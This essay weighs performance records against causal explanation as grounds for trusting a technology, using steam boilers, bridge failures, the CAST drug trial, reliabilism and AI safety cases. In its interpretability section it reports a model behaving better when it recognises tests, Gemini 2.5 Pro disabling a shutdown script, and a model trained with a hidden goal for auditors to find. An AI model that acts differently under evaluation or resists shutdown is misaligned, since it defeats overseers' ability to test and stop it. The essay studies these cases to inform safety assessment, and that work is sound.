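Leveson describes what happened when engineers used a powerful technology before they understood it. In the first half of the nineteenth century, high-pressure steam engines transformed industry and transport, but their boilers often exploded. Engineers soon knew a good deal about thermodynamics, the action of steam in the cylinder and the strength of materials, but little about how pressure built up in a boiler, how corrosion weakened it, or why it burst. Leveson says that attempts to add safety devices failed because of this ignorance, and that accident rates fell rapidly only well after mid-century, when engineers understood how boilers generate steam and could introduce effective procedures.

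The history of American steamboats supports the first half of her account better than the second. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, House members discussed banning high-pressure steamboat engines in 1824, but the proposal died because there was little time and almost no information about boilers. By 1838, explosions had killed more than 2,000 Americans, according to *Exploding Steamboats, Senate Debates, and Technical Reports*. That year Congress passed a law requiring inspections without specifying what standard a boiler had to meet, and the explosions continued.

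The Steamboat Act of 1852 was much stricter. Inspectors had to test every boiler once a year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. The working pressure could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch, so a boiler licensed for that limit had to withstand 165. The Act also required safety valves and stamped iron plates. Engineers and pilots needed a licence, which the inspectors could revoke. In engineering terms, the Act was a codified heuristic with a scope, a margin and a means of enforcement.

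The Act seems to have worked. A contributor to Scientific American recalled that disasters had been "constantly on the increase" before it, with three terrible explosions in a single week, and recommended similar laws to prevent others. That is one man's opinion, but the historian John Burke, in a 1966 article on the boiler laws, also found that steamboat accidents killed fewer people in the eight years after the Act than in the eight years before. Other changes may have contributed, and explosions continued. In April 1865 the boilers of the *Sultana* blew up on the Mississippi, killing more than 1,100 people. Still, if Leveson is right that engineers came to understand boilers only well after 1850, enforced rules were saving lives before the science was complete.

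But the people who wrote the rules knew something about the causes. In the 1830s the government had paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate explosions. Its experimenters tested popular theories, including the idea that boilers filled with explosive hydrogen, and measured how iron lost strength when heated. The pressure test makes sense only if boilers burst because the steam is too strong for the iron. That rough causal explanation was enough to show that inspectors should limit the pressure.

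After the 1852 Act, the Treasury introduced a more sophisticated device, which did less well. This patented safety guard depended on a metal alloy that was supposed to melt when a boiler overheated. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, treats it as a failure of scientific technology. Insurers later took a more practical approach. Marten, in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872), collected brief accounts of explosions for the inspection and insurance company where he was chief engineer. Insurers could learn this way because boilers exploded one at a time. The steamboat trade survived more than 2,000 deaths and kept learning. According to the fourth premise, this would not be possible with some kinds of AI.

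### Bridges that outgrew their record

Bridges provide a better test of the claim about extrapolation, because their builders went beyond the tested range on purpose. In 1977, the British engineers P. G. Sibly and A. C. Walker published a study of major bridge failures, including the Dee Bridge in 1847, the Tay Bridge in 1879, the Quebec Bridge in 1907 and the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in 1940. They found a common pattern in which engineers used a type of design successfully for years, then built longer or lighter versions until an effect that had been too small to matter in earlier bridges became large enough to destroy one. By then the engineers had largely forgotten the assumptions behind the design method.

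Robert Stephenson's railway bridge over the Dee at Chester had cast-iron girders strengthened with wrought-iron bars. Engineers had often used such girders for shorter spans, but those at Chester were 98 feet long. One of them broke under a train and five people died. Sibly and Walker thought the girder had twisted sideways under its load, whereas shorter girders were stiff enough to resist twisting. Other investigators have since blamed a fatigue crack in the iron, so the explanation is still uncertain.

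The Quebec Bridge was to have the longest span in the world, at 1,800 feet. Its engineers had lengthened the span from 1,600 feet without properly recalculating the weight. Large bridges have to carry mostly themselves, and their weight grows faster than their strength. If an engineer multiplies every dimension of a bridge by k, its weight grows by k³ but the cross-section of each part grows only by k², so the stress due to its own weight grows by

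k³/k² = k

A copy of a bridge that is twice as large has twice the stress. Lengthening the span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet adds 12.5 per cent to the stress, even if the engineer enlarges every part in proportion. During construction, parts near the base of the Quebec Bridge buckled, and the collapse killed 75 workers. This calculation could have alerted engineers to the danger, which a long record of smaller bridges would not have revealed.

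But Sibly and Walker chose bridges that had failed, so their study cannot show how often a stretched design fails. Many stretched designs have stood, including the George Washington Bridge in New York, which opened in 1931 with a main span of 3,500 feet, nearly twice the previous record, and still carries traffic.

The collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State is the most awkward case for people who want an explanation before deployment, because its engineers had a theory of how suspension bridges carry loads. Leon Moisseiff, who designed the suspended span, was a leading expert in deflection theory. The theory correctly showed that the weight of a long suspension bridge helps its cables resist traffic and steady winds, so its deck can be much more slender than engineers had once thought. The deck at Tacoma had girders 8 feet deep for a span of 2,800 feet, a ratio of 1 to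 350, compared with 1 to 168 for the Golden Gate Bridge. Four months after the bridge opened, a wind of about 40 miles an hour made the deck twist until it fell into the water. The theory did not account for how a moving deck and the air around it can amplify each other's motion.

Earlier engineers' rule of making decks heavy and stiff would probably have saved the bridge. Wind had wrecked several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, and John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, followed this rule although he had no modern theory of aerodynamics. Deflection theory gave his successors a reason to abandon it. They replaced a heuristic with an explanation that was correct about steady loads, without testing whether other loads mattered.

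Engineers responded by studying the effects of wind and began to test models of new designs in wind tunnels, rather than returning to short spans. Before building the Akashi Kaikyō Bridge in Japan, which opened in 1998 with a span more than twice as long as Tacoma's, they put a model of the whole bridge, about 40 metres long, in a specially built tunnel. They used theory to decide which properties of the bridge the model had to reproduce, then tested the model in wind to look for anything the theory had left out.

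## The argument that good performance is enough

A good test can catch what a theory has left out. If a scale model of the Akashi Kaikyō Bridge had twisted in the wind tunnel, its engineers would have known there was a problem even if none of them could say why it twisted. A developer may therefore reasonably ask whether theory is needed. The case for doing without it rests on three premises. The first is that a reliable method justifies trust even when nobody knows why it works. The second is that theory has a poor record of guiding machine learning, so a developer who waits for an explanation may never get a useful one. The third is that while the developer waits, people go without any good the method would have done.

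Anyone who accepts this argument will tell the developer with 10,000 clean reports to release the model once the record is long enough. Most people may already think this way. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that machine learning has spread widely despite its opacity because people implicitly trust any process that usually gets things right.

### Trusting a process nobody can see into

Philosophers call this attitude reliabilism and associate it with Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, you are justified in believing that there is a dog in front of you because people can usually recognize dogs by sight, even if you don't know how the retina works.

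*Grounds for trust* (2019), by Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, applies the idea to computer simulations too complicated for anyone to check step by step. Under their computational reliabilism, researchers may believe a simulation's results if the simulation yields trustworthy results most of the time. Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) extends the view to machine learning and contrasts it with the demand for transparency, under which people may believe an output only after someone has shown how the algorithm's inner workings led to it.

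Somebody still has to find out whether the algorithm is reliable. Durán relies on what he calls reliability indicators, which he sorts into three types:

- technical performance, including accuracy, error rates, the handling of data, and how well the same methods have worked in other programs
- scientific practice, which covers whether the program's concepts fit established knowledge and whether experts in the subject helped to build it
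- social acceptance, which comes from debate, independent testing and replication

No single indicator is decisive, and how much each one counts depends on the use.

Durán gives a good example of why high scores are not enough. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to sort faces into criminal and non-criminal. About 730 showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure, meaning that, given one random photograph from each group, it would rate the criminal's as more criminal about 95 per cent of the time. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggests that with the original labels it had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs.

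Durán thinks nobody was justified in believing the classifications made by Wu and Zhang's network, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and no accepted science connects it to the distance between a person's eyes. Other critics noticed that in the few examples Wu and Zhang published, the non-criminals wore white collars and seemed to be smiling, which is a likelier explanation for the network's accuracy. A network that had learned to recognise collars would do very badly on people in the street, despite doing very well on these photographs.

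Durán's defence of black boxes, the best-developed in philosophy, gives only qualified support to the premise about reliability. He accepts that nobody may know how an algorithm works inside, but he wants more than a record of good results. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, take the same view of people who work with an AI system, such as a doctor who consults one about a skin lesion. Researchers often check whether the pair makes fewer errors than either would alone. Ferrario and colleagues treat a history of passing this check as one indicator among several. A gain on average can hide worse results for some groups of patients, and a doctor and a program that both perform poorly can pass by making slightly fewer errors together.

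The developer of the fine-tuning method has a strong technical indicator but very little other evidence. There is no established science of honest reporting in language models for the method to fit, and no other team has replicated the result. The developer can pay for a replication, but Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, doubt that the other kinds of evidence will be available when people need them. Expert judgement and a history of use are good evidence only in fields with settled standards, and machine learning tends to unsettle the standards of the fields it enters. Grote, Genin and Sullivan suspect that computational reliabilism may presuppose what it is supposed to provide. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, lists the opacity of errors as another challenge. A user who can't see why a system failed can't easily judge whether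 the failure was isolated or will recur.

### Which cases to count

*Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* (Buijsman, 2023) shows how much a process's reliability depends on which cases are counted. In one experiment it cites, an image classifier recognised vehicles perfectly in typical positions, but when researchers rotated the same vehicles, it got 97 per cent of the possible poses wrong, in one case mistaking an overturned fire engine for a bobsled. The classifier is therefore reliable only if unusual poses are left out. Reliability also depends on the period measured. Programs that forecast what shoppers would order worked well until the pandemic changed what people bought.

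A case can also belong to several classes with different failure rates, which philosophers and statisticians call the reference class problem. Suppose a model reports falsely on one task in 10,000 overall, but on one in 100 of the tasks that take more than a day and one in 100,000 of the accounting tasks. A customer with a long accounting task could use any of these rates. Testing long accounting tasks would help, but the task also has a language, a tone and a date, and adding such features soon makes the class too narrow to contain any tests. Buchholz (2023) argues that deep neural networks can overcome some instances of the problem. That may help a network make predictions about a particular patient, but the developer needs to know how often the network itself fails.

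Buijsman's answer is to measure reliability only over inputs similar to the actual one. This fits the way people use AI systems, since a driver on a motorway does not care how the car would classify a bus standing on its front end. But similarity is hard to define. Buijsman himself cites pictures that look identical to people but that a classifier labels differently because of a single pixel. Someone has to know which features a classifier responds to in order to know which inputs are similar for it, and that knowledge is already part of an explanation.

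A reliabilist can reply that the developer may find these features by trial, varying the length, language and tone of the tasks and recording when the failure rate changes. This is correct, but changing one feature at a time and watching the result is an intervention in Woodward's sense, so a developer who establishes a method's range this way is acquiring explanatory knowledge of it.

Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. His example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments. It had succeeded in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. He adds that people had exaggerated many of the claims for it, so even the American record may have been weaker than it looked.

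The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that a single failure can be serious enough to make counting successes the wrong way to judge reliability. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) illustrates the objection with a face-recognition program that has always picked out the right suspect and then identifies an innocent person. The error hardly changes the success rate, yet Humphreys thinks people should stop calling the program reliable. A real example is the first Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Its engineers had reused guidance software that worked well on Ariane 4. The new rocket's higher horizontal velocity produced a value above 32,767, the largest the software could store as a 16-bit whole number.

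Durán replies that these errors occur when a reliability indicator is missing, incorrect or inadequate. With Ariane, nobody had properly verified the old software against the new rocket's flight path. He is right about Ariane, but a reliabilist could say the same after any disaster. The developer needs to notice the missing indicator beforehand. Ariane's engineers could have noticed it by reading the code and checking how large a velocity it allowed for, but nobody can read the assumptions of a fine-tuned language model this way.

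### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

Medicine provides the best evidence that people can manage without explanations. Designers of early medical expert systems thought a program should justify its advice using a causal model of the body and principles of treatment. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, objects that doctors often cannot justify their own decisions this way. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and they have treated bipolar disorder with lithium for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. London concludes that careful testing of accuracy matters more than explanation, because theories of disease are often too incomplete to rely on.

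A plausible mechanism can also mislead doctors. Many patients have extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors inferred that suppressing the extra beats with drugs would prevent deaths. The *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias* notes that they prescribed such drugs without verified evidence of this benefit.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested the inference in the late 1980s. The investigators enrolled patients who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. They first looked for a drug that suppressed each patient's extra beats. If they found one, they randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo. In the part of the trial that tested encainide and flecainide, 755 patients received one of the drugs and 743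 received a placebo, according to the final counts published in 1991. The investigators stopped this part early, after following patients for an average of ten months, because too many patients on the drugs were dying.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

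Patients on the drugs died about 2.4 times as often. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* gives ratios of 2.5 for all deaths and 3.6 for deaths from arrhythmia, which match the preliminary 1989 count.

The drugs tested in CAST had an excellent performance record, since they had suppressed the extra beats in every patient who entered the main trial. But the extra beats were a surrogate, meaning a quantity that stands in for the outcome people care about, and the surrogate improved while the outcome got worse. Writers on medical evidence usually cite CAST to show that statistics are a better guide than mechanisms, but it is equally strong evidence against trusting a good score on a surrogate. The 10,000 clean reports are a surrogate too, since customers care about what happens in use.

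*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes the philosopher Bennett Holman's view that drug companies' financial interests distorted the evidence in this case, so the case is not a sufficient reason to prefer statistics to mechanisms. An AI company that designs the tests for its own product has a similar interest in the result.

Even a good trial doesn't settle which other patients its result applies to. After CAST, doctors stopped giving flecainide to many people with heart conditions that the trial had not covered. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that this stretched the result too far. According to *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias*, the change exposed patients to the many side effects of the alternatives. Deciding whether these patients were similar to those in the trial in the relevant ways requires some idea of why the drugs had killed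 people.

Doctors can use treatments without knowing how they work, but AI developers lack much of what makes this possible. A drug trial from ten years ago still applies today because the human body has not changed, whereas a developer may replace a model within months. A language model can also recognise a test and behave differently because of it, while a patient in a trial cannot tell the drug from the placebo, and the patient's heart cannot behave better because it is being watched. Grote and colleagues add that randomised trials of machine learning systems raise problems that drug trials do not. For instance, a doctor who has used a program with one patient may treat the next patient differently even without it, which blurs the difference between the two groups.

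Developers have some advantages over doctors. They can run the same model on the same task a thousand times, changing one word each time. They can also run a randomised trial, giving half of their customers' tasks to a model trained with the new method and half to one trained without it. They can then pay people to check a sample of the reports. For reasonably common failures, the trial would provide much better evidence than 10,000 test tasks.

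### Theory's record in machine learning

In 2022, the AI safety researchers Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside advised their colleagues to learn from how machine learning had advanced. Far more people work on making AI systems capable than on making them safe, so capabilities research offers more evidence about what kinds of research can shape these systems. They argued that mathematical proofs had achieved little in capabilities research, which suggests that the approach does not suit deep learning. In a discussion of the essay, Woodside granted that a usable theory would give firmer assurance than trial and error, but he saw little reason to expect one for safety when none had arrived for capabilities.

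Statistical learning theory is a good example of what they had in mind. It limits how far a system's accuracy on its training data can differ from its accuracy on new data from the same source. In a simple version, training uses N examples to pick one of M possible functions. With 95 per cent confidence, the two accuracies then differ by at most

√(ln(40M)/(2N))

A network with a million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, can compute up to 2^32,000,000 different functions. With 60,000 training examples, the formula gives a limit of 13.6. This limit is useless because accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so two accuracies can never differ by more than 1. Yet networks of this size often do well on new data. Grote and colleagues call the conflict between the theory and the success of deep learning one of the deepest theoretical problems in the field.

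Morgan Rogers replied that Hendrycks and Woodside had drawn the wrong lesson. Theory had dominated machine learning for decades, until automated learning methods displaced it because they produced more capable systems. Theory might still make a system safe if people will accept a less capable one, as they already do when privacy laws keep useful data out of training. Rogers also pointed out that theorists had identified some failures, such as attacks on image classifiers, before anyone saw them in practice.

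The classifiers are a mixed example, because researchers first found by experiment that tiny changes could fool them, then used theory to work out faster ways to construct those changes. Evaluation awareness is a better example, because safety researchers had argued for years that capable models would recognise tests and behave better in them, and nobody observed more than minor instances until 2025. But their reasoning was informal, so its success does not answer the complaint about proofs.

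Theory has a better record in the design of tests. If the developer chooses a training method first and then tests it on fresh tasks, M is 1, and for 10,000 tasks the formula above gives a useful limit of 1.4 percentage points. The same reasoning shows why the test tasks must play no part in choosing the method. Suppose the developer had tried 50 methods on the same 10,000 tasks and kept the one with the fewest false reports. If each method really failed on 3 tasks in 10,000, each would have a 5 per cent chance of a clean record. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one would come out clean is

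1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

The winning record would then provide almost no evidence, so a developer who relies on performance alone still needs a theory of what that performance shows.

Much of the disagreement is about how much theory to fund. *Is theory good or bad for AI safety?*, an essay by a researcher at the AI safety organisation PIBBSS, criticises people for distributing millions of dollars based on slogans for or against theory. The essay describes some theoretical projects as excuses for scientists to fund their existing hobbies, and warns that even good theorists fall into "elegance traps", extending a programme long after it has stopped producing new ideas. It also criticises people who dismiss obvious improvements as too theoretical.

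### Looking inside the model

If anyone can explain why a safety technique works in a particular model, it is probably an interpretability researcher, who studies what happens inside neural networks. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would no longer try to explain nearly everything about how a network works. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda writes that his team instead chooses a problem that matters for safety, finds a proxy task that researchers can measure on today's models, and judges each method by whether it helps with that task.

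The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was a major reason for the change. When a language model processes text, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds an activation x from a much longer list of features, most of which are zero. Training typically minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

Here x̂ is the reconstructed activation, the f's are the non-negative features, and λ sets the penalty for using them. Researchers then look at the texts that make a feature large and try to name the concept it represents, such as a harmful request.

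In the first half of 2024, the team worked on getting sparse autoencoders to rebuild activations more accurately with fewer features. Nanda says he did not learn much from this, because nobody knew what a better score was useful for. The team then compared sparse autoencoders with the far simpler linear probes. A probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the concept as present if the total is high enough. The researchers had predicted that a detector built from a few meaningful features would work better than an ordinary probe on unfamiliar inputs, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders were good at finding things that nobody had thought to look for, but they performed worse than simpler tools when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect.

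This was a severe test of a claim about interpretability, and the claim failed. Nanda's favourite success was much cruder. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the measured rate of misbehaviour was zero, but the model had become much better at recognising tests. To get a rough direction for "this is a test", researchers took the model's activations on prompts that said it was in a test and subtracted its activations on prompts that said it was talking to a real user. When they removed this direction from the model's activations as it ran, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

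Nanda thinks the episode shows that a simple tool can be useful without anything like full understanding. It is at least as much a problem for the view that good performance is enough. The model's perfect record was misleading, and the researchers discovered this because they had a partial explanation of it that they could test by intervening. The direction they removed may have included other concepts, and removing those might have caused some of the misbehaviour, though the DeepMind researchers think this is unlikely.

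The researchers also explained one behaviour without looking inside the model. While working on maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it could not reconcile finishing the problems with allowing the shutdown. When they added an instruction that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. By Woodward's test this is an explanation, even though it doesn't describe the network's internal mechanism. Some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification, so the explanation did not hold for every model.

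Critics fear that researchers will pursue proxy scores instead of understanding. Studying a model's internals takes extra work, and under the new approach, researchers who do it must also beat simple methods that skip that work. One critic predicts that only research that raises the score will survive, and that people will stop asking what it taught them about the model. The critic points to a recent method in which one language model describes another's activations in words. Its developers warn that the descriptions may include things that are not in the activations, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced which words. Such a tool could help an auditor find problems without explaining anything.

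Another critic doubts that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for. A field that asks every project for a practical result within a few years might never produce a theory of that kind. Even a sympathetic review in April 2026 called it an open problem how to tell when a proxy has stopped tracking the real goal. Heart specialists had the same problem before CAST, and could have gone on for years finding better ways to suppress extra beats.

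Defenders of the new approach answer that a proxy task can test understanding. A researcher who thinks she understands a behaviour can predict how an intervention will change it, then try the intervention. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams who did not know the goal to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could use the model but could not examine its internals or training data, did not. This is weaker evidence of understanding because the training data included documents that revealed the goal, so a team could succeed by searching for them.

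This answer is convincing for explanations of a particular behaviour in a particular model, which is what the developer of the fine-tuning method needs. It is less convincing for an ambitious theory that might take ten years to make its first prediction. The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should keep pursuing such theories, but thinks too many already do. The comparison with Newton and Darwin also leaves out scientists who followed their curiosity too but found nothing.

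The premise that theory has a poor record therefore holds for proofs about large networks and attempts to explain a whole network, but not for small causal explanations, which have already corrected test results that developers might otherwise have believed.

### The price of waiting

Suppose a hospital could use a diagnostic program that nobody can explain and that would save 500 lives a year. If an explanation would take ten years, waiting for it would cost 5,000 lives. In general, let B be the benefit per year, T the number of years, q the chance that an explanation would reveal a fatal flaw that testing had missed, and H the harm the flaw would do. Waiting is worthwhile only if

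qH > BT

If doctors would notice the flaw and withdraw the program before it had killed 1,000 people, waiting would be a mistake even if the flaw certainly existed. If the flaw could kill all eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance that it existed would justify waiting, because qH would be 8,000.

Nobody can measure a one-in-a-million chance that a system has an unknown flaw. Someone who estimates it at one in a billion gets a qH of 8 and reaches the opposite decision. The formula also assumes that the explanation will arrive on time, that no rival releases a similar system in the meantime, and that people get the full benefit of a program they don't understand. Some philosophers of medicine dispute the last assumption, arguing that a less accurate program can do patients more good if doctors can interpret its advice correctly.

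Iterative deployment avoids much of this dilemma. If developers first release a system for a few low-risk uses, they get some of the benefit immediately while H stays small.

Delay does further harm when the unexplained technique is one that improves safety. Suppose the developer's current model reports falsely on one task in 100 and will stay in use until something replaces it. Even if a model trained with the new fine-tuning method reported falsely on 3 tasks in 10,000, the highest rate consistent with the test results, switching to it would remove 97 per cent of the false reports. Customers would be better off with the new model, whether or not anyone could explain it. A rule that forbade unexplained techniques would keep the more dangerous model in use.

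This reasoning holds only if everything else stays the same. Suppose the old model makes a false report on 1 task in 100, and people checking its reports catch 99 of every 100 false ones, so customers act on a false report in 1 task in 10,000. Because the new model produced 10,000 clean results, the developer stops paying for the checks. If the new model's true failure rate is 3 in 10,000, customers will act on three times as many false reports as before, even though the new model makes less than one-thirtieth as many.

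## Joining both kinds of evidence in a safety case

A model's training and the checks on its reports protect customers together, so a developer has to make a case for both to show that a new model is safe. Safety engineers do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators began to require one for every offshore oil and gas platform after the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people. Buhl and colleagues' argument about debate was a sketch of a safety case for an AI agent.

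### Claim, argument, evidence and doubt

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard division into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement, either true or false, about a property of a particular thing, such as "this model reports falsely on at most 3 in 10,000 bookkeeping tasks". Evidence is material that establishes a fact, such as the results of 10,000 test tasks. An argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim. In this example, the argument is the 3/n calculation, together with the premise that the test tasks are a random sample of the bookkeeping tasks customers will set.

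If a customer wants to use the model for legal research, the argument also needs the premise that legal research is similar to bookkeeping in whatever way matters for honest reporting.

Many engineers add a list of doubts to the safety case. They ask what could make each step false, then either remove the doubt with more evidence or explain why they accept it. One doubt about the clean reports is that the checkers may have missed some false ones.

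Leaving doubts out of a safety case can be fatal. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The fire probably started when fuel reached a very hot pipe. The Nimrod had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded that the people responsible had treated it as paperwork and assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying was safe anyway. The record was accurate, but it had made them less careful in looking for hazards.

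### Seven kinds of evidence

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and related arguments and sorted the evidence into seven kinds. The table adds an example of each for the invented fine-tuning method, but only the first example exists so far.

| Kind of evidence | What it consists of | Example for the fine-tuning method |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Tests, attacks by testers, studies of users | The 10,000 clean reports |
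| Comparative | Results for the system and a baseline on the same measures | False reports by the old and new models on the same tasks |
| Model-based | Risks calculated from a probability model or a simulation | A forecast of the worst report among 100 million |
| Expert-derived | Structured judgements by specialists | Auditors' estimates of how often logs are incomplete |
| Formal | Proofs and automatic checks of a design or program | A proof that a program deletes any claim missing from the log |
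| Operational | Records from real use | Weekly checks of a sample of customers' reports |
| Mechanistic | Analysis of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour | The change in the reports when researchers remove the model's internal sign that it is in a test |

In a safety case, a performance record serves as empirical, comparative or operational evidence, and a theory can serve as formal or mechanistic evidence. Model-based evidence usually needs both, because someone has to choose the model's form and then fit it to data.

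Theory also enters a safety case through its arguments. The 3/n limit is one example, and what Lee and colleagues call a root-cause argument is another. In a root-cause argument, engineers explain a failure and show that they have removed its cause. In one of the paper's examples, a risk-management program keeps crashing after long use. The engineers suspect a memory leak, corrupted data or overheating. They find that memory is leaking and update the part of the program that manages it, and the crashes stop. The engineers use the explanation to choose the repair, then test the explanation against the program's record afterward.

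Some common arguments use hardly any theory. In another example, a developer infers that a new language model is safe because it scores at least as well on safety benchmarks as models already in wide use. This argument assumes that the older models are safe, which perhaps nobody has shown. Lee and colleagues often found this weakness in the literature, where studies claimed that a system was no worse than a baseline without saying what assurance there was for the baseline.

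About forty of the listed studies use empirical evidence, and only six use mechanistic evidence. At most 10 per cent of the studies connect their claims to monitoring after release. Safety cases evidently rely on tests far more than on explanations, but this may be because few explanations of AI systems are available, and it doesn't show that tests are enough.

### How much a second line of support adds

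A safety case that needs many claims to be true deserves less confidence than any one of them. If a case needs ten independent claims and engineers are 99 per cent sure of each, they can be only about 90 per cent sure that all ten are true. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines part of a case about misuse of AI in cyberattacks that has this structure. It conjectures that very high confidence would be hard to reach even for individual claims, especially those about the future, and suggests that several different arguments for the same claim might help.

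How much they help depends on whether they can go wrong together. Suppose a developer has two lines of support, and either would prove the claim if its assumptions were true. Each has a 1 per cent chance of resting on a false assumption. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, show that the remaining doubt is then at most the probability that both lines have failed. If the lines are independent, this is

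0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or 0.01 per cent. Now suppose that half of the doubt about each line comes from one shared assumption, such as that the model's log is complete. There is a 0.5 per cent chance that this assumption is false, and then both lines fail. The other half of each doubt is separate, and these separate failures coincide with a probability of about 0.005 × 0.005, or 0.0025 per cent. The total is

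0.5% + 0.0025% ≈ 0.5%

which is 50 times as much doubt as before. A third or fourth line that also needs a complete log could never bring the doubt below 0.5 per cent. The developer would do much better to investigate the log, since halving the doubt about the log would halve almost all the doubt that remains.

A performance record brings another source of doubt, because a system can pass a test by luck. Bloomfield and Littlewood give the example of a safety system that responds correctly to 4,603 test demands. If the test represents real use, an engineer can be 99 per cent confident that the system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. If the engineer is only 99 per cent sure that the test represents real use, the total doubt roughly doubles, to 2 per cent. Ten times as many tests would remove practically all of the doubt due to luck, but would not reduce the doubt about whether they represent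 real use.

They also join a record to a proof. Let α be the doubt that the record leaves when its assumptions are true, p the probability that those assumptions are false, and q the probability that the proof's assumptions are false. The most doubt that each can leave is

record alone: α(1 − p) + p

proof alone: q

both, if their assumptions are independent: q × [α(1 − p) + p]

If α, p and q are all 10 per cent, the record alone leaves 19 per cent doubt, the proof alone leaves 10 per cent, and the two together leave 1.9 per cent. If both sets of assumptions were false 5 per cent of the time, instead of the 1 per cent expected by chance, the two together would leave 5.5 per cent, so the second line of evidence would still help, but much less.

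Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that independence between lines of evidence is realistic. An engineer who discovers that the tests did not represent real use may reasonably suspect that the people who designed them also misunderstood what the system had to do. The proof may then be about the wrong property. They think engineers may sometimes be able to choose lines of evidence with complementary weaknesses. A theory and a record are good candidates because each can cover conditions that the other leaves out.

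A single test failure refutes a proof that the system cannot fail in that way. But if it is the only failure in about 6,600 demands, the test record still supports a failure rate below one in 1,000 with 99 per cent confidence.

### Good news that lowers confidence

A second line of evidence can occasionally make an engineer less confident in a safety claim. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a probability model of a safety system that must fail less than once in 1,000 demands. In one line of evidence, engineers verify the program against its specification. In the other, they run 4,602 tests, and an oracle (a person or program that judges each result) finds no failures. Either the specification or the oracle may be wrong, and because people often base the oracle on the specification, both may be wrong together.

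In one example, verification alone and testing alone each leave 12 per cent doubt, and together they leave 4.5 per cent. Multiplying the two doubts would have given 1.4 per cent. Even the 4.5 per cent figure depends on a favourable assumption that the two mistakes coincide less often than they would by chance (10 per cent of the time instead of 17.5 per cent). In a less favourable example, each mistake has a 20 per cent probability, and they coincide 10 per cent of the time instead of the 4 per cent expected by chance. Testing alone then leaves 7.4 per cent doubt, and adding verification reduces it only to 6.2 per cent.

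When Littlewood and Wright made the two mistakes almost always coincide, successful verification slightly increased the doubt. An invented example shows how this can happen. Developers test 1,000 models using written definitions of a false report. The definition is right for 900 models and too lenient for 100. In both groups, half of the models are bad, meaning that they make false reports too often. The tests pass only the 450 good models when the definition is right, but all 100 models when it is too lenient. Of the 550 models that pass, 50 are bad, or 9.1 per cent.

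The developers then try to prove that each of these models meets its definition. The proof always succeeds under a lenient definition, but the right definition is harder to satisfy, and under it the proof succeeds for only 80 per cent of the good models. This leaves 460 models that have passed both the tests and the proof (360 + 50 + 50), of which 10.9 per cent are bad. A successful proof makes it slightly more likely that the definition was lenient, and the tests had already removed the bad models that a proof under the right definition could have caught.

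A single record can have a similar effect. In another of Littlewood and Wright's examples, an expert is 99.6 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The system then passes 17,921 tests without a failure, and the expert's confidence falls to 66.8 per cent. The expert had expected about four failures per 10,000 demands, or about seven in these tests. Finding none suggests that the oracle is missing them, and the expert believes that a faulty oracle usually comes with a faulty specification.

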